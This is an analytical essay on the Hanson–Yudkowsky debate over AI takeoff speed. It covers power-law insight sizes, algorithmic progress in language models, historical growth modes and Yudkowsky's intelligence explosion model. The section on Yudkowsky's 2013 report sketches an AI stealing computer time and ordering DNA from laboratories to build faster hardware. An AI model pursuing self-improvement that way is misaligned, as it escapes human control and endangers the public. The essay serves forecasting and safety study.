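If insight sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.16, which gives the rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of results, the largest 1% of insights supply more than half of all progress. With an exponent of 3, they supply about 5%. Hanson's claim that most value comes from small innovations therefore holds only if the exponent is above about 1.18, where the largest 1% supply half. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average size is infinite, and a single insight can outweigh all the others together.

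Hanson didn't give an exponent with his comment, so Yudkowsky could have accepted the power law and still expected a few insights to account for most of the progress. The example also adds insights up as if they were independent, whereas real ones often work only in combination.

### Hanson's test with citations

Hanson returned to the subject in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, after he and Yudkowsky had argued over the Go program AlphaGo Zero. He wrote that unusually lumpy progress was the main reason he understood for expecting one AI system to pull far ahead. Yudkowsky had been impressed that AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people knew about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

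The analogy works for earthquakes because we have long records of them. For AI, the exponent is in dispute, and one very large advance can be strong evidence about it. If there have been ten thousand advances, an exponent of 1.16 implies that about 48 of them should be at least a hundred times the smallest size. With an exponent of 2 we should expect one, and with an exponent of 3 only 0.01. One such advance would therefore be good evidence against 3, but not against 2. However, we have no common scale for comparing AlphaGo Zero with other advances, and it was only a game-playing program.

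Hanson proposed using existing citation data to test whether machine learning depends more than other fields on a few large advances. Larger advances tend to get more citations, so if it does, its citations should be unusually unequal. He cited a review in *Science* showing that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the results follow the same distribution in most fields. Hanson expected recent machine learning to follow it too, but he didn't check.

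I would not put much weight on the result either way. The same review describes a model in which papers attract citations partly because they already have many, which could make citations very unequal in every field, regardless of how large the advances are. Hanson himself raised the possibility, though he thought it unlikely, that citations depend on a paper's rank within its field, so that the best paper of the year gets about the same share whether it contains a revolution or a modest improvement. Citations also miss advances that companies keep secret, which are the kind most likely to give one project a lead.

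A reader of the post made a different objection, that even if every paper is a small step, the last step can have a sudden effect. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb. None of them alone added to its yield, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

Hanson has kept his view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that no academic field is lumpy as measured by citations, and that innovation is mostly many little things with an occasional bigger one. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, from 2023, he calls three things quite rare: very lumpy advances, advances that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the first two are probably correlated, which would make getting both more likely than if they were independent.

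*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of several decades of measured performance in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental and looked fairly smooth from year to year. This supports Hanson, though a curve that is smooth over years can contain jumps that give someone a lead for a few months.

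### Breaking down the progress of language models

The most direct test is to take a modern AI system apart and measure what each idea contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for language models, which learn to predict text, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They measured each improvement by how much computation it saves in training, so a method that reaches the same prediction accuracy with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain.

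Ho and colleagues (2024) studied hundreds of published models and estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling efficiency about every eight months. That gain could have come from hundreds of small ideas or a few large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues first took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. It had 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Most of the components turned out to matter only a little:

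- A newer way of telling the network the order of the words saved a factor of 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple formula each artificial neuron applies, saved a factor of 1.17.
- The standard modern method of adjusting the parameters beat an older one by a factor of 1.67.
- Changing the point at which the network rescales its internal signals saved a factor of 1.87, and a newer way of rescaling them saved a factor of 1.09.
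- Different schedules for slowing down the learning changed the result by less than 5 percent.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from adopting the transformer, gives 21.7. But when the researchers compared the complete modern transformer with the older type of network, they measured a gain of only 7.9. They suggested an analogy with a Model T engine, which would run even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

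Even after adding other people's estimates for improvements they couldn't test, they reached only about 76, far short of 22,000. They then checked whether the gains depend on the amount of computation by training transformers of up to 29 million parameters and comparing them with LSTMs, the standard design before 2017, which read text one piece at a time.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from the same 7.9 at the first experiment's level of accuracy to 29 at a more demanding level. According to the team's fitted curves, the advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM gets ten times as much computation. A transformer with components from 2017 improved with scale almost as quickly as a modern one, so the later changes brought a small gain that was about the same at every size.

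The researchers extended these curves to the computing budgets of 2023. Because gains multiply, the last column compares their logarithms. For example, two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each gets half the credit.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
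| All the other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

This is much lumpier than Hanson's picture of innovation. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000 by Ho and colleagues, and the gap may include many small ideas that nobody tested. But even if small ideas made up the whole gap, the switch to transformers would account for about 59 percent of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a critic who thinks the 22,000 estimate is about ten times too high, which would eliminate the gap.

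The extrapolation is the weak point, because the budgets of 2023 were some five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and small errors in a curve grow over that distance. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, holding the measured small-scale result fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. In all these variations, however, the transformer and the rebalancing of data still accounted for most of the gain.

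The study covers only the efficiency of training, and only up to 2023. It doesn't test the effect of better training data, which may have mattered a good deal. It also leaves out later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the switch to such models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. That could be another large advance, though these models also cost more to run.

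### Is the transformer one insight?

Judged by its parts, the transformer looks like the product of many insights. Researchers were already using its central technique, attention, in translation to let a network draw on the most relevant words in a passage. They also had the shortcut connections and signal rescaling that make deep networks trainable. "Attention Is All You Need" combined these and dropped the LSTM's step-by-step reading. This fits the older researchers' complaint that every new architecture is a rearrangement of old ones.

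I would count the transformer as one large insight, judging by its effect. Its parts had been available separately without producing the same gain, and a developer who switched from an LSTM got most of the benefit at once. Hanson may have been right that such an advance comes from combining existing parts, but wrong to expect it to be a minor addition.

Suppose one company had discovered the transformer in 2017 and kept it secret. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM was about 77-fold with the amount of computation that notable models typically used that year. Computing budgets for such models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so rivals who stayed with LSTMs would have needed roughly three years to catch up by spending more, and longer once the company increased its own spending. Researchers at Google instead published the design, and everyone could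 use it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions, observes that AI developers have since largely settled on this one architecture.

If we count the transformer as many small insights, a long secret lead becomes harder to imagine. A company that kept it secret would have taken most of the parts from published work, so its rivals could have experimented with the same parts. It would have been one good combination ahead until someone else tried it.

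Neither way of counting makes it likely that a small project could have pulled far ahead. At the scale of the small experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, which is useful but would not have let a team in a basement compete with a large company. The team might not even have recognized the transformer's importance, because its advantage was much smaller at that scale than at larger ones. The transformer was a large insight, but it mainly helped people who already had a lot of computers.

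The gains from the transformer also came gradually. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same further improvement, which doubles their efficiency. The series seems to become about 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. An apparently steady stream of new ideas may therefore be one old idea applied with increasing computation, so smooth curves like the ones Grace found are weaker evidence for many small insights than they seem.

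Foom would also need more than one such insight. The AI would have to use the first to find a second, and so on, much faster than everyone else. Gundlach and colleagues found only one change of the transformer's size in the eleven years they examined. An AI might find the next ones sooner than people would, but it might then have to wait for hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training computation to use them. If an AI has 100 units of computation, improving its algorithms from a quality of 10 to 100 makes it ten times as capable, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until it gets more computation. Real algorithms needn't be this limited, and some future insight might work just as well on a small machine, but the small-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues found were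 all modest.

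## What does the history of economic growth predict?

Hanson based his forecast of very fast growth on the history of the world economy, not on how many insights it takes to build an AI. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divided that history into a few long growth modes with sudden jumps between them, and asked what another jump would look like.

### Steady growth with rare jumps

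Hanson started from estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. The economic historian Brad DeLong had extended these estimates back to one million BC. Nobody recorded production for most of that time, so DeLong inferred it from population estimates. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

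In Robin Hanson's simplest model, each growth mode has its own fixed rate, and world product is the sum of all the modes. A fast mode can exist for a long time before anyone notices it. A sector that starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 860 years, takes about 150 years to reach half of the total. Overall growth then speeds up within a few decades.

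Four modes fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. Hanson also included an earlier process, the growth of the largest animal brains, which he estimated from fossils.

| What was growing | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| A mode Hanson could not identify | 58 years | 1730 |
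| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson suspected that the model needed the 58-year mode only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough. He preferred a version in which neighboring modes can compete or help each other. Farming took over abruptly because hunters and farmers competed for land and labor, while the transition to industry was slow because farming and industry helped each other. In this version the 58-year mode disappears and industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but industry does not supply half of world product until 2020. The economy of 2000 was doubling only every 15 years because it was still in transition.

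Hanson also had to explain why an economy capable of faster growth had not grown that fast before. He suggested a new mode might need an economy of a certain size or density, or a certain level of technology. He noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and at that time world product still took about a century to double. The next mode might likewise already exist as a small sector, and he mentioned computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years. But he wrote that fast-growing sectors almost always slow once the rest of the economy limits them, so a fast sector is weak evidence of a new mode.

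### From fifteen years to a few weeks

Hanson estimated the next growth mode's doubling time by assuming that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. If we treat the industrial revolution as one transition, we can calculate this estimate by dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by each past speed-up.

| Transition | Speed-up | 15 years divided by the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunters | 148 times | 5 weeks |
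| Hunters to farmers | 267 times | 3 weeks |
| Farmers to industry | 57 times | 3 months |

These speed-ups are close to the range of 60 to 250 that Hanson gave in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, as quoted in the blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008). If we instead count the 58-year mode as real, the industrial revolution becomes two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times. Repeating the first would give a doubling time of one year, and repeating the second would give four years.

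Hanson's preferred model starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15 and gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision is misleading because the estimate depends on the 6.3-year figure, and the world economy had never grown that fast.

The forecast also changed from one text to the next. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000, the abstract of Hanson's paper gave "days, not years". *Outside View of Singularity*, which he posted on 20 June 2008, gave a week to a month, while Yudkowsky's 2013 report cites the earlier paper for a month to a year. Over one year, an economy with a one-year doubling time would double, while one with a one-week doubling time would grow by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion.

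Hanson was less sure of the date. If industry lasts through as much growth in world product as one of the earlier modes did, the simple model puts the next transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on the mode. The preferred model gives 1976 and 1996, which have both passed without a transition. Counting the growth in another way moves those dates to 2067 and 2075. This range of dates is roughly what he meant in 2008 when he wrote that another transition was perhaps overdue, and would be substantially overdue in a century.

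He tested the models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simple model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold. World product actually grew 37-fold. The simple model did respectably, but industry was already well under way in 1900, so the test shows that the model could follow a growth mode that had already begun. It is little evidence of whether the model could have predicted a new one.

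### An economy of copied workers

Hanson thought the next jump could come from machines that can do people's jobs. His paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", also from 1998, models an economy with such machines, and his November 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom" describes a version with emulations. In that version, a company with an emulation of one skilled worker can make as many copies as it has hardware to run.

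Investors today can quickly build more factories, but they cannot quickly produce more engineers. Suppose output follows the textbook formula *Y* = *A*·*K*^0.3·*L*^0.7, where *K* is machinery, *L* is labor and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling machinery alone raises output by only 23 percent, while doubling both machinery and labor doubles output. If hardware can do the labor, investors can increase both by buying more hardware.

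For example, suppose emulations do all the work in a business, and a million dollars' worth of computers and machines produces a million dollars' worth of goods a year. If the owners reinvest half, the business grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in less than two years. If computers also halve in price every two years, the number of emulations more than doubles each year.

None of these emulated workers has to be smarter than the person whose brain the company scanned. A thousand copies of an engineer get more done than one, but they may all be stuck on the same problem. In the terms of the foom debate, emulation owners reinvest intelligence in more computing power at constant returns, which is enough for fast exponential growth. Hanson's argument therefore depended only on minds becoming cheap, not on their becoming better, as Yudkowsky's did.

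Tom Davidson later made a related argument in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. He found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if AI lets capital substitute very effectively for labor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a precise condition. Steady exponential growth requires output to rise exactly in proportion to accumulated capital. If doubling capital yields even slightly less than double the output, growth eventually slows.

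Growth does eventually slow, but that can take a long time. If output rises with capital to the power of 0.95 instead of 1, the growth rate (before wear and tear) falls by 11 percent each time capital grows tenfold. Capital would have to grow a millionfold before growth slowed to half its original rate. A shortage of something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy, is a more serious problem because it could push the exponent much lower.

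A bigger difficulty for Hanson is that his mechanism doesn't produce his forecast that the economy would double every few weeks, which comes from the pattern of earlier jumps in growth. In his main example, machine intelligence raises annual growth from 4.3 to 45 percent, which shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Hanson added that the doubling time might fall to "even much less", but this model explains a tenfold speed-up much better than a hundredfold one.

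### Which past cases count?

Hanson defended his use of that pattern as an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. An inside view works through the details of the case at hand. He argued in *Outside View of Singularity* that people are biased toward inside views because they forget how quickly errors build up in a long chain of reasoning. He also predicted that people would argue that the next transition was an exception, as they had with the dotcom economy.

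Yudkowsky's first reply was a satirical dialogue in which Plato takes the outside view of death. Plato insists that death is obviously like sleep, and concludes that our souls go on existing in the house of Hades. Yudkowsky fairly points out that a resemblance between two cases supports a forecast only if the outcome has similar causes in both.

He later made this argument using the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect higher prices and change their behavior, and the relationship would no longer hold. Lucas concluded that economists should base forecasts on microfoundations, the underlying causes that stay the same when policy changes.

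Yudkowsky thought that one cause of growth, the design of the brain, was about to change. Growth under farming and industry came from brains that stayed much the same, so it doesn't show what happens when brains improve too.

This is a strong objection to anyone who extends today's growth rate. It is weaker against Hanson, who predicted that the growth rate would jump. His June reply to Yudkowsky, that the arrival of human brains sped up growth no more than farming did, also applies here. But that comparison was his only example. He also had no microfoundations for the size of the jumps, so we can't tell whether the next cause would produce a jump of similar size.

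Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which events belonged on the list. Yudkowsky called it "the wrong list" because farming "sets too low a standard", in a comment on Hanson's UberTool post in their ebook. He preferred to compare AI with events such as the origin of life and the arrival of human brains. That choice is reasonable if one expects AI to be at least as important, but those events share no measure of growth from which to calculate a doubling time.

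In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this sort of argument "reference class tennis". A commenter had grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly been right 0 percent of the time. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry and concluded that it was perhaps overdue. Both were taking an outside view, and each conclusion depended almost entirely on the choice of class.

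Hanson replied that it was unfair to treat him as trying to end the discussion with one projection, since he had offered many other arguments. He accepted that outside and inside views lie on a continuum, but thought the important question was how well people had tested the abstractions they used, a concern he also raised in "Test Near, Apply Far".

By that standard, exponential growth is a good abstraction, because economists have used it successfully for many periods and countries. The claim that jumps in growth are all of similar size has much less support. Hanson found that pattern in three past transitions, and nobody had used it to predict a fourth. His forecast of a doubling time in weeks depends on this untested claim.

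### Continuous acceleration

Other researchers have described the same history without separate modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve whose percentage growth rate rises as population rises. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, but any curve of this kind reaches infinity at some date. The actual population growth rate has instead been falling since 1968.

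Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful attempt to apply this idea to world product. At the center of his model is the equation

growth rate = *s*·*y*^*B*

where *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is greater than zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman added random shocks, such as epidemics, and estimated *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC.

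With this value, each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. The doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years. The next three would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and the infinite series of doublings would end by about 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, because by his model the economy should already have been growing faster than it was.

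*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains why economic growth might accelerate. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output. Doubling technology as well doubles what those inputs produce, so output quadruples. The economy can now invest four times as much, which triples all four and raises output ninefold, from 4 to 36. Growth accelerates because everyone can use a new idea without using it up, and this can happen even if new ideas get harder to find.

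Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth could become very fast, most plausibly because of AI, or could collapse, but he doesn't think output will become infinite. When he added to his model natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed.

He also used his model to test whether the industrial revolution was a real break. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from there. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. When he repeated this for 1870 and 1913, adding the latest data each time, output was again above the 90th percentile. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than we would expect from smooth acceleration with random shocks. This supports Hanson's modes, but growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts, and Hanson's modes don't explain that either.

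In Hanson's own comparison of the two approaches, his best accelerating curve had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for his four growth modes, and it reached infinity in 2004. But some of the improvement comes from extra flexibility, because four modes need eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a growth rate for each), while a simple accelerating curve needs only about three.

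More recent work supports a mixture of sudden jumps and gradual acceleration. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, doubling roughly every 1,900 years, and then slowly accelerated. Around 1700, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. Hanson would expect a jump like this, but population growth then kept accelerating instead of settling at a new steady rate. Around 2000, it began to fall behind the hyperbolic curve.

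Hanson's modes and smooth acceleration have similar long-run implications. Roodman pointed out that if the modes continued, each a hundred times faster than the last, they would fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time, as smooth acceleration would. The theories differ mainly in how much warning they imply. Under smooth acceleration, growth should rise to 5 percent and then 10 percent before it reaches 100 percent, whereas under Hanson's theory it can stay near 4 percent until a few years before the transition is complete.

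A third possibility is that productivity was never growing exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, and that these amounts occasionally change. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, the first doubling takes 50 years and the next takes 100. This pattern allows for rare jumps, but it contradicts the assumption that doubling times stay fixed between jumps.

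### How good are the early figures?

All these models rely on numbers that historians partly guessed. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six population datasets and finds that all of them rest on "educated guess-work". Many researchers use figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they did "not often" just pull numbers out of the sky.

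Hanson's only population estimates from before 10,000 BC were about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. Growing from 10,000 people to the 4 million of 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 230,000 years. If the starting population were 100,000, the doubling time would be about 375,000 years, and the speed-up at farming would be about 435 times instead of 267. So a tenfold error in the starting population would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. But so few estimates cannot show that growth was steady between them, and Hanson's source said only that the evidence could not rule out exponential growth.

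The modern figures contain guesses too. DeLong (1998) reasoned that official statistics miss the value of entirely new kinds of goods, so he multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by an additional factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily". Spread evenly over two centuries, this adjustment would account for about one of the five doublings of world product in the twentieth century.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed the case for long-run acceleration, doubts that we can learn much from the data about growth before modern times. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, his estimate of *B* ranged from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so he couldn't rule out plain exponential growth. He didn't put much weight on this result either, because the data were so poor.

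Paul Christiano replied with a simpler comparison. If population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase over the ten thousand years before the year 0. The actual increase was far smaller, which is good evidence that growth sped up at some time after 10,000 BC, even with very rough data. But the comparison doesn't distinguish smooth acceleration from Hanson's theory, in which farming took over around 4700 BC.

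In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky says it is undisputed that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution than at any time before. He leaves open whether the faster growth came from continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth. Better statistics about recent centuries could help settle this, but they can't increase the number of past transitions available to study.

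### What three jumps can support

Suppose we accept Hanson's dates and doubling times, count industry as one transition, and treat the three speed-ups as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The standard formula then gives an 80 percent chance that growth will next speed up by a factor of between about 24 and 710, so that the economy doubles in between about a week and seven months. The 95 percent range for the doubling time runs from less than a day to more than five years.

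One of the three speed-ups compares the size of animal brains with the output of humans, which are very different things. Without it, even the 80 percent range runs from less than a day to about seven years. These ranges also assume that there will be another transition and that its causes will resemble those of the earlier ones. Yudkowsky disputed the second assumption, and three cases are too few to refute him.

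The history supports a weaker claim, which Davidson calls an ignorance perspective. Growth has sped up enormously before, for reasons researchers still don't fully understand, so we should give some probability to it speeding up again. That is enough reason to take a doubling time of a year or a month seriously, but not to choose between them. The history also doesn't show whether the growth would come from billions of copied workers or from a few minds that had learned to improve themselves.

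## How did the 2013 report turn the argument into growth curves?

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI published on 29 April 2013. The announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, described the 93-page report as an explanation of an open problem in MIRI's research program. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, had surveyed models of rapid technological growth in 2010 and found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could happen. Hanson's model of emulations did not fill the gap because it left out minds smarter than people.

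Yudkowsky asked whether a mind could keep getting good returns from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called this microeconomics because such a mind would choose between investments much as a company does. It would put its effort where the return was highest and look for ways around anything that slowed it down, which uranium in a reactor cannot do when a control rod slows the reaction.

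He also narrowed the question to how fast a mind could improve if it tried to improve as fast as possible and people put no new obstacles in its way. He wanted to avoid a circular argument in which someone says that an explosion doesn't matter because a monitoring system would prevent it, then replies to doubts about the monitoring by saying that an explosion is impossible anyway.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

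Yudkowsky sorted opinions by *k*, the multiplication factor from Fermi's nuclear pile, which here means how many units of further improvement one unit of improvement leads to.

In the case he called the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. The argument for it is that most problems require a search through a huge number of possibilities, so each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computing as the one before. An AI that invests an amount of work *w* then gets back only the logarithm of *w*. It can reinvest this return, but that gives it only log(*w* + log(*w*)), and then log(*w* + log(*w* + log(*w*))). With *w* = 100 and natural logarithms, the series looks like this:

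| Round | Work invested | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.605 |
| 2 | 104.605 | 4.650 |
| 3 | 104.650 | 4.651 |

The first reinvestment raises the return by about 1 percent and the second by about a hundredth of 1 percent, after which the AI gains almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's illustration, engineers build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies accomplish only slightly more than one copy would. People are cheaper to employ than such AIs, faster chips stop being worth the cost of new factories, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

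The series levels off partly because he has the AI add only its latest return to the original 100 units in each round. If it could build on everything it had done so far, its total work would grow without limit, to 104.6, 109.3, 113.9 and so on. But its return per round would reach only 5.0 after ten rounds and would take about 1,200 rounds to double. Logarithmic returns rule out an explosion in both versions, but progress stops only in the first.

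"Intelligence combustion" is the case in which *k* is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they earn and discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, there is no reason to expect AIs to be different. One AI would also be tiny next to an economy of seven billion people, so most progress in AI would come from the rest of the world. Growth would speed up gradually as AIs became cheaper and did more of the work, giving people some chance to react.

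The economy's *k* is hard to determine because it depends on how long a round of reinvestment takes. With growth of 4 percent a year, *k* is 1.04 if a round takes a year, but about 1.003 if it takes a month.

In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short. In a nuclear bomb, *k* is 2.3, and at that value ten rounds multiply the original gain by about 4,000. The rounds are short because the AI can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build a factory. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI eventually becomes clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines that can make much faster computers.

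Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer quick returns even when slower ones looked much larger. If the AI can keep reinvesting, an investment that multiplies its resources by 1.001 in an hour will multiply them by about 6,300 in a year, which beats an investment that multiplies them by 100 in a year. This requires equally good opportunities to remain available for thousands of rounds, and anyone who expects a fizzle would deny that they will.

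### Can one number cover every level of ability?

Yudkowsky warned that his three cases were points on a spectrum that compressed several independent quantities. A critic in a later online discussion saw no reason to expect returns to follow one smooth curve from AIs far below human ability to AIs far above it. Another participant agreed, but thought the returns that matter are those for the systems people have now or will build in the next few decades.

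Suppose an AI with an ability of 100 makes a first improvement of 1 point, and *k* is 1.2. If *k* drops to 0.8 after ten improvements, the AI levels off at about 147. If *k* drops to 0.8 after forty improvements, the AI levels off at about 12,300. Progress is identical in both cases for the first ten improvements, so nobody could tell the two AIs apart by watching it.

The criticism is right about the three cases, but Yudkowsky did not assume that *k* stays constant. He especially wanted to know how steep the curve of self-improvement would be near human ability. As in 2008, though, he doubted that research would become much harder just as AIs took it over. His clearest example was about computer chips.

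### Engineers who run on their own chips

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip tends to double at regular intervals. Yudkowsky used a simplified version, in which computers double in speed every eighteen months. His calculation goes back to a post of 5 December 2008, "Sustained Strong Recursion". A reader, Tim Tyler, had argued that Moore's law already feeds on itself because engineers use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky answered that using computers is different from running on them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling might take nineteen months, and that with computers from ten years in the future it might take seventeen.

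Jed, a reader who had worked at Intel, disagreed. Chip designers depended heavily on simulations, and he estimated that computers from ten years in the future would let them finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But he cautiously assumed no speedup in developing manufacturing processes, which limit how many transistors fit on a chip. So Yudkowsky had underestimated how much the engineers relied on computers, but manufacturing could still have kept Moore's law close to its usual pace.

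Yudkowsky then imagined that everyone in the economy, including the engineers, was software running on the newest chips, and that their robots and instruments sped up at the same rate. The engineers take eighteen months to double the speed of chips. On the new chips they think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and the infinite series adds up to 18/(1 − ½) = 36 months. Chalmers's speed explosion is the same sum with a first doubling of two years.

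In this version the engineers get faster only when a doubling is complete. If they instead move onto each slightly better chip as soon as it exists, they also speed up during the doubling. Let *s* be the speed of computers, starting at 1, and *t* the time in months. For engineers who always think at the same speed, Moore's law is

d*s*/d*t* = (ln 2/18)·*s*

which doubles *s* every eighteen months. If the engineers think *s* times as fast, progress is *s* times as fast too:

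d*s*/d*t* = (ln 2/18)·*s*²

The solution is *s* = 1/(1 − *t*·ln 2/18). It reaches infinity when *t* = 18/ln 2, or after about 26 months.

| Doubling | Months it takes if engineers upgrade after each doubling | Months it takes if they upgrade continuously |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 13.0 |
| Second | 9 | 6.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| All of them | 36 | 26.0 |

In both columns, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The totals differ because continuous upgrades shorten the first doubling from eighteen months to thirteen, and all the later ones in proportion. Yudkowsky gave the 36-month sum in 2013 along with a continuous equation, *y*′ = *e*^*y*, in which *y* is the time the engineers have experienced. With eighteen-month doublings, this equation is the same as the one for *s*².

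The method also works if Moore's law is irregular. In 2008, Yudkowsky supposed that chips would stop improving from 2020 to 2030. If the engineers had begun running on chips in 2008, they would be 256 times as fast when they reached this gap. They would then get through the ten years without progress in about two weeks of calendar time.

### Why he did not expect it to happen

Yudkowsky wrote in the same post that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". Physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time, and nobody had explained how a whole civilization would come to live inside its own computers. He also thought the scenario left out the most important possibility, that the engineers might become smarter. In 2013 he wrote that the dominant species on the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons. An AI would also have little reason to wait for a new generation of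 chips if it could improve its code or spread to more existing ones.

He still thought the calculation supported a weaker conclusion, that faster researchers should produce faster chips. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law kept to its usual schedule even past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would keep going because of superintelligent machines, and seemed to suggest that designing chips might get harder at the same rate as the machines got smarter.

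Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. He asked people to imagine minds thinking a million times as fast as ours, which would get through a year of thought in thirty-one seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about twenty-one hours. It is hard to believe that such minds would still need eighteen months to design the next chip. They might need that long to build the factory, though, so he assumed faster robots as well.

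His calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but chip companies have had to spend more and more. If each doubling takes 50 percent more work than the last, the doublings take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and the whole series adds up to 72 months. If each takes twice as much work, every doubling lasts 18 months and growth is only exponential. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows.

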